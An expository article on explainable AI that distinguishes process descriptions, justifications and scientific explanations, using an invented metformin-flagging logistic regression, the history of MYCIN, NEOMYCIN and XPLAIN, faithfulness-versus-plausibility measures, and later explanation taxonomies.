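# Types of explanation in explainable AI: process descriptions, justifications and scientific explanations

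## What does an AI explanation explain?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Programs that could explain their own conclusions existed in the 1970s, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the present field to 2016. In that year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on opaque models, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. They read the regulation as containing a "right to explanation". Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, finds no broadly agreed definitions of "explanation", "interpretability" or "transparency", and warns that his own conventions may contradict other people's.

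Much of the trouble comes from the word "why". Someone who asks why a system gave an answer may want to know what happened inside the system or why the answer is true. The difference is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### An invented model and patient

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category based on a description of the case. In machine learning, a developer chooses the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, called learned parameters. The procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a set of past cases whose categories people already know. Large neural networks have billions of them. The classifier in this example has four, and both it and the patient are invented.

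The model flags metformin, a common diabetes drug, as unsafe for some patients. It looks at three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent: a kidney filtration rate below 30 (in millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size), age over 75, and heavy alcohol use. It computes a score

$$z = -2 + 3(\text{filtration below 30}) + 1(\text{age over 75}) + 0.5(\text{heavy alcohol use})$$

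and turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The model is a logistic regression that flags a drug if p is 0.5 or more. The patient has a filtration rate below 30 and is over 75, but does not drink heavily, so z = -2 + 3 + 1 = 2, p is about 0.88, and the model flags the drug.

That is a local explanation, which explains one output. A global explanation covers the whole model, and this model is simple enough to explain in full because its three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of patient. The four kinds with a filtration rate below 30 get probabilities from 0.73 to 0.92, and the other four get probabilities from 0.12 to 0.38. So the model flags exactly the patients whose filtration rate is below 30. Age and alcohol change the probability but never the flag, which is easy to miss in the formula. Nobody can do this for most real models. According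 to Mittelstadt, a complete view of a model's logic is practical only for fairly simple models with few features.

### Two questions in one word

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum, and whatever accounts for it the explanans. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that something must link the two, usually causation, in which the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum. They blame much of the confusion in XAI on people who don't state the explanandum. They say it could be the model's prediction, the real-world fact that the model is meant to predict, or some intermediate part of the model.

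Miller's (2017) review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Every why-question presupposes the explanandum, the thing to be explained. "Why did the model flag metformin for this patient?" presupposes that the model flagged it, which anyone can confirm from a log. "Why is metformin unsafe for this patient?" presupposes that the drug is unsafe for this patient. If the model is wrong about that, the question has no answer, however well we can explain the model's arithmetic. More generally, Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a scientific explanation requires both the explanandum and the explanans, the statements that explain it, to be true.

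Even a question about the model alone can be ambiguous. Miller's survey found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unspoken. The kidney feature fully explains why the model flagged this patient rather than passing them, while age explains why the probability was 0.88 rather than 0.73. Someone who asks why the patient was flagged and is told "age" will come away with a false belief about the model's decision.

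XAI methods mostly explain the model. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, notes that the explanandum usually includes a model such as a neural network. Afroogh and colleagues hold that XAI by default explains the model and not the world, but that the people who receive the explanations take them to be about the world. In their example, a loan model ranks age as important, though age may have no connection with default. The model may be using age to subtract age-related variation from other features that do predict default, in which case statisticians would call age a suppressor variable. Similarly, the weight of 1 on age in the metformin model is a fact about the formula, and showing that age itself makes the drug more dangerous would take medical evidence.

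It is easy to slip from one question to the other. Miller made up a dialogue between a person and a program that sorts pictures of small animals. The person asks why a picture was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. The person then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The first reply relies on a claim about animals and the second on a claim about labels, and only the second claim would still be true if the labels were wrong.

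Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, warn XAI researchers to be "mindful of the blurry line between describing things in the world" and explaining how the AI arrived at its classifications. They also note that people had by then offered many things as explanations, including decision trees, feature lists, bar charts, proof paths and diagrams of algorithms. They don't support the warning with an experiment, but later work includes examples of the problem.

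Afroogh and colleagues describe one such case. BERT, a language model, was choosing scanning protocols in neuroradiology, and a method named Integrated Gradients was used to mark the words that most influenced its choices. Removing the marked words made the model perform much worse, so it did rely on at least some of them. Experts who reviewed the marked words found that they often left out the clinically decisive concepts and included generic or spurious terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the marks frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. Here they apparently confuse the model with the world, a mistake they criticise themselves. Their conclusion doesn't follow from their evidence, which would be explained at least as well if the marks were roughly right about the model and the model was relying on the wrong words.

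### Three sentences about one flag

Here are three things a doctor might read beside the flag for the invented patient.

- **Process description** (an account of the steps by which the system reached its output): "The model started at -2, added 3 for filtration below 30 and 1 for age over 75, and the total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, which is above the cut-off of 0.5."
- **Justification** (reasons a person can weigh for accepting the output, whether or not the system used them): "The drug's US label rules out metformin below a filtration rate of 30, and this patient's rate is below 30."
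- **Scientific explanation** (an explanation that rests on laws, mechanisms or study results about the domain): "The kidneys clear metformin from the blood, so in a patient whose kidneys filter this slowly the drug builds up and raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of lactic acid."

The process description explains an event in a computer, the raising of the flag. The justification explains to a doctor why anyone should accept the flag. The scientific explanation is about the patient's body, and it would be just as true if no one had built the model. All three mention the kidneys, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse.

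However, one of these explanations can be false while another is true. Suppose a technician replaces the model with one that gives the kidneys a weight of 0 and flags everybody over 75. The new model still flags this patient. The process description is now false, but the other two sentences are as true as before. Or suppose a clerk typed in the wrong laboratory result and the patient's filtration rate is really 80. The process description is still true, since the model did receive a 1 for that feature and did add 3, but the justification is false. The general pharmacology is also still true, but it doesn't apply to this patient, whose filtration isn't slow.

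Or suppose pharmacologists discover that they had the drug's mechanism wrong, but the rule stays on the label because patients with poor kidneys still do badly on it. Then only the scientific explanation fails. Afroogh and colleagues give a related real example, the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades on the strength of clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not fully understood.

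Freiesleben and König contrast reasons for a decision with its causes by defining justifications as good reasons and explanations as the actual reasons. (Their "explanation" is close to what "process description" means here.) Miller likewise says that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily aiming to describe how the system made it. Usage is less consistent elsewhere. Afroogh and colleagues define scientific explanations as a kind of justification in their glossary. This is partly right, because a doctor can accept the flag based on the sentence about lactic acidosis. That sentence can be both a scientific explanation and a justification, but either way it does not describe how the model produced the flag.

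How an explanation is produced also matters. The process description above is read directly from the model's own arithmetic. If the hospital had a separate program that received only the flag and the patient's record, looked up the drug label and printed the justification, that would be a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the output by a method separate from the one that produced the output. Post-hoc methods are often meant to describe the model's process, for instance by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one, and some do this well. Freiesleben and König have in mind the extreme case of an "explainer" with no access to the model beyond the single prediction. Such a program can produce excellent reasons, but they would match the model's actual process only by luck.

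### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can succeed by being faithful or by being plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg defined the two terms this way in a 2020 paper and argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the definitions and that view. An explanation's accuracy can be judged against different things, so it helps to specify which one is meant. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), for example, uses "fidelity" for accuracy about the underlying model in some settings, and about source documents and domain knowledge in others. In what follows, faithfulness always concerns the system, and claims about medicine are called true or false.

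Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can consult people. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the HateExplain benchmark, for which annotators highlighted the parts of a text that could justify their own decisions about it. Researchers can then score a model's explanation by how much it overlaps with the highlights. A high score shows that the explanation resembles a person's reasons, but not that the model used those reasons.

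The justification for the metformin flag would do very well on a test like that, and it even names the feature that determines the flag. But when the technician set the kidney weight to 0, the separate program printed the same sentence, which was just as convincing but would now mislead anyone who took it for an account of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a stricter form of this check, under which an explanation method has explained nothing about the model if it gives the same output after someone has randomised the model's weights.

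Some experimental evidence suggests that plausibility and fidelity do not always change together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested ways of training a model so that its explanations highlight the evidence people consider relevant. Two of the training methods could raise fidelity to the model, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. Another could make the model more robust against misleading shortcuts in the data while lowering the measured fidelity of its explanations. These were controlled image-style tasks with planted shortcuts, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other settings, but the results are enough to show that one property can't be inferred from the other. High fidelity also doesn't show that the model's process is sound, because an explanation can accurately describe a bad process.

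Measuring faithfulness is harder. The invented model's whole process is visible, but a large model's process can't be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare several of these proxies in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep only the features that the explanation names and check how far the model's probability falls. A small fall suggests that the explanation is faithful. To measure comprehensiveness, they delete the named features instead, and a large fall suggests faithfulness.

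An explanation of the metformin flag might name only the kidneys. Keeping only that feature lowers the model's score by 0.15, to 0.73, and deleting it lowers the score by 0.61, to 0.27. For an explanation that names only age, keeping only age lowers the score by 0.61, and deleting it lowers the score by 0.15. The kidney explanation does better on both tests, and the tests will never disagree on this model because its score is a sum, so deleting the named features removes exactly what they contribute.

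That stops being true once features interact. Suppose another model is given a patient with all three features. Poor kidneys alone give a probability of 0.7 and age alone gives 0.2, but age and alcohol together give 0.9, while kidneys and alcohol together give 0.75. The explanation that names the kidneys still scores higher on sufficiency (0.7 against 0.2). The one that names age now scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting age lowers the probability to 0.75, while deleting the kidneys lowers it only to 0.9. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. On their account, the general definition of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. Whoever runs the evaluation has to settle both and defend the choice for the use at hand. They don't conclude that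 faithfulness is an empty idea.

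## How did expert systems explain themselves?

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules its builders collected from human experts. Researchers at Stanford built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for patients with blood infections or meningitis. Physicians and programmers wrote its rules one at a time, rather than training it on past cases. Each rule had the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". They gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number between -1 and 1 that measures how strongly the conditions count for or against it.

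MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that printed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that a physician could use the same printout if it were in English. Translation was fairly easy because the rules were uniform. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how every rule combined basic expressions from a library of 60, each with an English template whose blanks the program filled in.

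### Up and down the history tree

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and checked their conditions. Any condition it couldn't yet settle became a new goal, which it pursued by trying further rules or asking the physician. It recorded this process in a history tree. Each node held a goal, the questions and rules MYCIN had tried for it, and the reason any rule had failed. MYCIN placed each new goal below the rule that had raised it.

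Randall Davis, another member of the project, wrote the two commands that let a user move around this tree. WHY went up, from a question to the rule that needed the answer and then to the goal behind the rule. HOW went down, from a conclusion to whatever had established it. Scott and colleagues print a session that moves along this short chain:

$$\text{caught in hospital?} \xrightarrow{\text{Rule 037}} \text{family of organism} \xrightarrow{\text{Rule 003}} \text{identity of organism}$$

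When MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY and the program prints Rule 037. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up to Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. The physician then asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative, and it cites Rule 027, again with a certainty of 0.8. When asked the same about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

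After the consultation, a user could also ask why the program had not reached a particular conclusion. The program would find the rules that could have led to that conclusion and print what had prevented them from doing so. When a user asked how it had concluded that an organism was E. coli, it listed three rules with the running certainty after each (0.47, 0.55, 0.74), along with the 0.3 that the physician had supplied earlier.

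All of these answers are process descriptions, and close to ideal ones, because the program read them from a record of its own run. But the explanation routines never read the code of the rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that decided which rules to try. Programmers had instead written their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, some explanations would have become false without looking any different.

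### Three ways to explain a clogged filter

When Southwick reviewed the field in *Explaining reasoning* (1991), researchers had been building expert systems that could explain themselves for about fifteen years. He distinguishes scientific explanations from procedural ones. A scientific explanation is a hypothesis that accounts for an observation. For example, if a dog comes in soaking wet, the hypothesis that it is raining would explain why. A procedural explanation describes how a process or state came about, which for a reasoning program means how it reasoned.

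Scientific and procedural explanations can use the same facts and rules in opposite directions. For example, a program might hold the fact P and the rules P → R and R → S. In a scientific explanation, someone observes S and proposes P to account for it. A procedural explanation shows that the program started from P, derived R and then derived S.

Southwick divides procedural explanations into three kinds and illustrates them with a program that diagnoses cars. In the example, the program has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die.

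- **Reasoning trace:** the user reported a spluttering engine, and the program has a rule that connects spluttering with the filter.
- **Strategic:** there are three engine subsystems to check, and the program started with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there.
- **Deep:** a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

In the symbols above, a trace lists P → R and R → S, and a strategic explanation gives the reason the program applied P → R rather than another applicable rule. A deep explanation shows that P leads to R because P leads to P′ and P′ leads to R.

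The deep explanation is an odd fit for this list. The sentence about petrol, like the one about lactic acidosis in the metformin example, describes a mechanism in the world, although "deep" suggests a closer look inside the program. Southwick classes deep explanation as procedural because it supports a rule that the program used. However, the trace shows that the program used the rule, and the deep explanation adds only that the rule is a good one.

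He also criticises traces. MYCIN gave every user the same text, whether novice or system designer. Traces include variable names, so a programmer who names variables carelessly makes the explanation unreadable. They also include rules that exist only for bookkeeping or speed. Another researcher adapted a scheme of 13 question types to expert systems. The usual WHY and HOW commands covered at most three of them and left out comparisons, such as "which is better, X or Y?"

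### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey found a more basic problem when he tried to teach with MYCIN's rules. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students, reasonably assuming that rules good enough for diagnosis would be good enough to learn from. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports that he was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student. His best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 (he and others elsewhere quote it as under 7).

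A student who asks MYCIN about this advice gets the rule. Asking WHY again leads up to the goal of choosing a drug, and asking HOW leads down to the patient's age. No combination of the two commands gives the reason for the rule. Clancey sets out that reason as a chain: tetracycline binds in growing bone, this discolours the teeth, this is an undesirable change in the body, so the physician shouldn't give the drug. MYCIN contained none of these steps. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 that asked why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but still couldn't see why it was correct.

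The metformin model has the same gap. It could be written as the rule "if the filtration rate is below 30, flag metformin", and a perfect trace of that rule would contain nothing about lactic acid.

MYCIN's explanation was faithful to its process even though it left out the fact about teeth, because MYCIN did not use that fact. Physicians may not use it either. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they offered reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting conscious steps. The middle steps of the chain hardly change from one patient to the next, so nobody needs to go through them each time.

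The reason for the rule matters when a case is unusual. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, treating it is worth staining the child's teeth. A physician who knows that the rule exists to prevent staining can choose to break it, but the trace alone doesn't distinguish it from a rule against a lethal overdose.

A reason can be useful to a student without being true. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose" because it helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this account, but it still led students to the right diagnosis. A teacher might rate this justification highly, even though it doesn't correctly describe what happens in the patient or in any program that applies the rule.

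### What the rules left out

Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. He works through a rule for cases of bacterial meningitis where the only evidence is circumstantial: if the patient is taking corticosteroids, consider E. coli and two other bacteria.

Support knowledge is the reason the rule is correct. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Structural knowledge classifies the things the rule connects, with steroids as one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences and the three bacteria as unusual causes of meningitis. Strategic knowledge is the plan that makes it sensible to use the rule at this point, which here is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes. For tetracycline, the support is the causal chain involving the teeth, and Southwick describes the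 strategy as considering side-effects before prescribing.

An accurate trace could still mislead if it left out the strategy behind the rules. One of MYCIN's rules listed two conditions: the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but a reader would take it as evidence about the infection. Similarly, if a student wanted to know why MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another, often the only true answer was that it tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had typed them in.

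The certainty factors had a similar problem. Clancey notes that in causal rules they generally combined probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it was not to overlook a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who took 0.8 in a trace to be a probability would therefore misread it, even though the trace was accurate.

Clancey then rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy in separate meta-rules, meaning rules about which line of inquiry to follow. One meta-rule was to pursue unusual causes if there were any, so the program looked up the unusual causes of the disease it was considering and investigated them. When asked why it mattered whether a patient had been in hospital recently, NEOMYCIN could therefore answer that it was filling in the past medical history. That answer was much closer to what a teacher would give, and it was as faithful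 as MYCIN's traces because the meta-rules did steer the program. But the rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out what their rules and conditions were for.

Meta-rules don't supply support, so they wouldn't have helped with tetracycline. To provide support, Clancey wrote a separate demonstration program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and leaves the patient open to infection. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain's lining.

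### Recording the reasons while writing the program

In *XPLAIN* (1983), Swartout compares an expert system to a cook who bakes a good cake by following a recipe, without knowing what the baking powder is for. Whoever wrote the recipe knew the reason but didn't write it down. Swartout's solution was to have a program write the expert system and record why it wrote each part.

He tried this on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In informal trials of the existing version in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how the program calculated things, what its questions meant, and why its advice was sensible. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The person running the trial had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. A translation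 of the code into English would have shown the reduction but not the reason for it.

XPLAIN starts from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts. For instance, digitalis and excess calcium in the blood both make parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set the beat, and several competing pacemakers can set off a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles contain methods, such as how to anticipate sensitivity to a drug. Southwick describes each principle as having a goal, a rationale that ties it to the domain model, and a prototype method. An automatic programmer begins with a broad goal, finds a principle that serves it, uses the facts to fill in the details, and repeats this with smaller goals until it has working code. For calcium, the result is an instruction to lower the digitalis dose if calcium is high, with a stored path from that instruction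 back to the facts about heartbeats.

The same method would work for metformin. An automatic programmer could derive the rule about filtration rates from the fact that the kidneys clear the drug and the principle that drugs should be withheld if they would build up to dangerous levels. It could also keep the rule linked to that fact and principle.

The justification that XPLAIN prints is faithful to how the program was created, because the facts it cites determined the code. It does not describe the run, since the advisor does not use facts about pacemakers when it adjusts a dose, just as MYCIN did not use facts about teeth. If the fact about calcium were wrong, both the instruction and the justification would be wrong, and someone who read the justification might notice the error.

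A justification still doesn't prove that the advice is right. Clancey came to see all support knowledge this way. He first thought of it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Ten years later he preferred to call it a design rationale, since people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. XPLAIN is also limited to justifying programs that it has written, and Swartout had used it to rebuild major portions, but not all, of the digitalis advisor.

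### A second line, built for the reader

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) thought existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it, because those explanations were little more than traces of the system's reasoning. A good explanation, they argued, often has to reorganise that reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem to solve. The expert system is left unchanged, and once it has reached a conclusion, a second program builds a "line of explanation", a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion.

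A reconstructive explanation can be clearer than a full trace. For example, a rule-based metformin checker might try a rule about alcohol, which fails, then a rule about age, which settles nothing, and finally a rule about filtration, which raises the flag. A full trace lists all three steps in order. A reconstructive explainer could explain the flag in two sentences, by saying that the patient's filtration is slow and that the kidneys clear metformin. This leaves out the two rules that didn't affect the result and gives the doctor a fact about metformin that the checker never contained.

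Suppose the checker actually raised the flag because of the rule about age. An explainer that uses only the patient's data and the conclusion would still print the same two sentences, just as the separate program did after the technician set the kidney weight to 0.

The more loosely the second line of reasoning follows the first, the less faithful the explanation is. Wick and Thompson describe reorganising the actual reasoning, so their explanations at least start from it. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) presents a tool for machining plans that does not rely on the trace, so it can offer only "possible lines of reasoning" that may justify whatever part of the plan the user questions. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* notes that some experts by then wanted the knowledge used for explaining completely separate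 from the knowledge used for solving the problem.

A decent defence of reconstructed explanations is that human experts give them too. According to Clancey, a physician reaches a diagnosis through associations looser than causal principles, then uses a causal argument to check that everything fits. A colleague who asks for the reasons will hear that argument rather than how the physician arrived at the diagnosis, and this is usually what the colleague wanted. But such an explanation doesn't help someone who has to find a faulty rule in a program or wants to know how the program will treat the next patient. Southwick warns that an explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. A doctor given a reconstructed explanation can dispute its medical claims, but has no way to dispute the steps the program actually took.

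A program can achieve some of this clarity more simply by leaving steps out of its explanation. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that reasoned with causal rules and scored each concept for complexity. In one example, a user asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The program tells a relative beginner that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, it adds that bone breaks down before the calcium rises and that calcium in the urine increases afterwards. Each link in the short version summarizes a series of links in the long one, so the user loses detail but still gets the same causal chain. However, Wick and Thompson wanted explanations to include reasons missing from the rules, which abridging can't supply.

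### From written rules to learned parameters

Learned systems have the same tetracycline problem. The steps a program executes need not include the reason its output is right, and a better record of the steps won't add it. Reconstruction can also be used with learned systems, since developers can train one neural network to write justifications for another's outputs.

XPLAIN's solution mostly does not carry over to trained models. It worked because the program had reasons behind it that could be recorded as it was written. A complete log of the metformin model's training would show which patients' data raised the kidney weight to 3, but it would contain no principle about drugs building up in the blood. Developers could record why they included filtration rate as a feature, but that covers only the part of the model that a person designed.

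The bigger difference is that people chose all the vocabulary in MYCIN's trace before the system was used on any patient. The terms weren't always clear. As authors added rules, "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and cultures free of contamination, and Clancey points out that the knowledge base didn't include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. Still, a physician could read a step and disagree with it. The metformin model keeps some of this advantage because its features have human names, although no expert asserted that poor filtration is worth 3 and age 1. Engineers can record every multiplication in a large neural network, which makes a trace at least as complete as MYCIN's history tree, but the intermediate values have no English templates. Somebody has to work out what those values represent, and if they get it wrong, the explanation will be readable but describe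 a process that didn't happen.

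## What types do current taxonomies distinguish?

Southwick was writing about programs that ran on written rules. Later taxonomies also cover learned models, but they differ in what they sort by. Some sort explanations by the question a person asks, others by where the information came from, who needs it, or what someone could change after hearing it. So the same explanation can get different labels in different taxonomies, and the same label can have different meanings.

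### The nine types of the Explanation Ontology

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations mainly by the question they answer. An ontology here is a software-readable vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. This one is meant for people who design AI systems. A designer who knows what users will ask can look up which type of explanation would answer it and what the system needs to produce that explanation.

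The types came from a literature review by Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*. Computer scientists had already documented the contrastive, counterfactual, case-based and trace-based types well, but the reviewers had to draw on other fields, such as philosophy, for the statistical, everyday and scientific types.

The table shortens each type's question and applies the type to the metformin flag. "Trace-based" is the ontology's term for a process description. The patient, the past case, the patient counts and the simulation are all fictional.

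| Type | Question | What must exist first | Example for the metformin flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Where else has the system given this advice? | A similar earlier case that had an explanation | "Last month the model flagged metformin for a 79-year-old with a filtration rate of 26, also because of the kidneys." |
| Contextual | What in the wider situation prompted this advice? | Useful information beyond the description of the case | "The check ran because a doctor renewed the prescription this morning." |
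| Contrastive | Why this output and not that one? | A second possible output, and the facts that would have led to it | "The model flagged metformin instead of passing it because filtration is below 30." |
| Counterfactual | What if the input had been different? | Another set of inputs, and the output for them | "With filtration at 30 or above, the model would not have flagged metformin." |
| Everyday | Why does this advice make sense? | An account of the world that suits the user's general knowledge | "Weak kidneys are slow to clear this drug, so it builds up." |
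| Scientific | Which studies support this advice? | Evidence from scientific work that bears on the case | "Studies show that the kidneys clear metformin, so slow filtration raises the risk of lactic acidosis." |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if someone followed the advice? | A working imitation of the situation, with similar inputs | "In a simulation of this patient, most of the drug had left the blood a week after the last dose." |
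| Statistical | How often does this outcome occur? | Counts or likelihoods from data | "Doctors judged metformin unsafe for 45 of the last 50 patients over 75 with filtration below 30." |
| Trace-based | What steps did the system take? | A record of those steps | "The model started at -2, added 3 and 1, and turned the total of 2 into a probability of 0.88, above the cut-off of 0.5." |

The trace-based, contrastive, counterfactual and case-based sentences are about the model. The contextual sentence is about the software around it. The renewed prescription explains why the check ran today but not why the probability was 0.88, because it is not one of the model's three inputs. The everyday, scientific, simulation-based and statistical sentences are about patients and a drug, and their truth does not depend on the model.

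The statistical sentence is probably the easiest to misread, because a doctor who sees "45 of 50" beside "0.88" could take both for the same kind of number. The first is a count of patients, and the second is the output of a formula. If the technician changed the weights, only the 0.88 would change.

An everyday explanation only has to suit what the user already understands. For Clancey's medical students, the discredited story about bacteria eating glucose was one. A scientific explanation must meet a stricter condition on evidence, but the system need not have used that evidence. Chari and colleagues allow a scientific explanation to rest directly on scientific knowledge, or on a recommendation that used scientific knowledge. The metformin model contains no pharmacology, so its sentence can qualify only by resting directly on scientific knowledge. A program that reasoned from pharmacology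 could print the same sentence as a description of its own process, and both sentences would be labelled "scientific".

*Explanation Ontology* (Das, Gruen and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the same resource, keeps the nine types and adds data, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance explanations. Several of these aren't about how the system reached an output. A responsibility explanation, for example, names the people who run the system and the person to contact for a human review. A rationale explanation gives the reasons that led to a decision, in a form that lay people can follow. This definition assumes that a lay person could follow the reasons behind an output, which may not be true for a large neural network.

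The additions also overlap with the original types. The 2022 version separates scientific explanations from mechanistic ones, which describe how the parts of something like an organ work together. Its sample question for the scientific type is about "the biological basis" of a recommendation, and the one for the mechanistic type is also about "a biological basis".

### Which change would remove the flag?

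To find a counterfactual for the invented patient, we change one feature and run the model again. With filtration at 30 or above and everything else the same:

$$z = -2 + 0 + 1 = -1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

The probability is now below 0.5, so the flag disappears. If we leave the kidneys alone and make the patient 75 or younger:

$$z = -2 + 3 + 0 = 1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

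The flag stays. Both results answer the ontology's question about what different inputs would have produced. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a counterfactual explanation more narrowly, as one that gives the smallest change to the features that would change the prediction to a chosen one. Only the kidney sentence meets that definition. Changing the kidneys and the age together also removes the flag, giving a probability of 0.12, but it is a bigger change than necessary.

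Most models have far more features, many of which can take any value in a range. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that people could then offer arbitrarily many counterfactuals for the same decision. They ask what would make one counterfactual better than another. Choosing the smallest change doesn't fully settle this, because somebody has to decide how many years of age count as much as one point of filtration.

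A counterfactual also does not necessarily reveal how the model works. If the hospital replaced the model with a one-line rule that flags every patient with filtration below 30, both statements about the flag would remain true, although the new program never computes z. Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactuals can therefore protect a company's intellectual property. Counterfactuals also concern the model's input rather than the patient's body. If a clerk typed 35 instead of 25, the flag would disappear, but the patient's kidney function would not change.

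Contrastive and counterfactual explanations look almost the same here because the model has only two outputs. They differ more when there are several. In an example from the ontology, a clinician asks why a system recommends drug B over drug A. The answer is that the patient's blood sugar is high, so drug A isn't enough, and that the guidelines prefer drug B. This explanation compares two outputs without changing any input. Mattioli and colleagues instead class both counterfactual and example-based explanations as contrastive.

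### Source, depth and scope

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe an explanation by its position on three dimensions instead of listing types, so that someone specifying a system can say what it must be able to explain.

**Source** is where an explanation's information came from. An explanation is introspective if its information came from the process that made the decision and kept its meaning in the explanation. If the information came from a separate module, or from watching the system's inputs and outputs, the explanation is called a post-hoc rationalisation. Some cases are intermediate, such as a program that draws on a neural network's internal values without repeating the exact operations that produced the output.

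**Depth** is how far back the explanation goes. The shallowest explanations identify the attributes (input features) that mattered, such as "filtration and age". Those at the next level show how the model used them, as in "filtration added 3, age added 1, and the total was above the cut-off". The deepest explanations cover how the model came to be that way, as in "the weight is 3 because doctors had judged metformin unsafe for most of the past patients with slow filtration". Sheh and Monteath think XAI researchers have largely forgotten this last level. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image caused the error, and also what in the system's training did, since that may suggest where else it will make the same mistake.

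**Scope** is whether an explanation covers particular decisions or teaches something more general. "The model flagged this patient because filtration is below 30" explains one decision, while "The model flags exactly the patients with filtration below 30" teaches a general rule.

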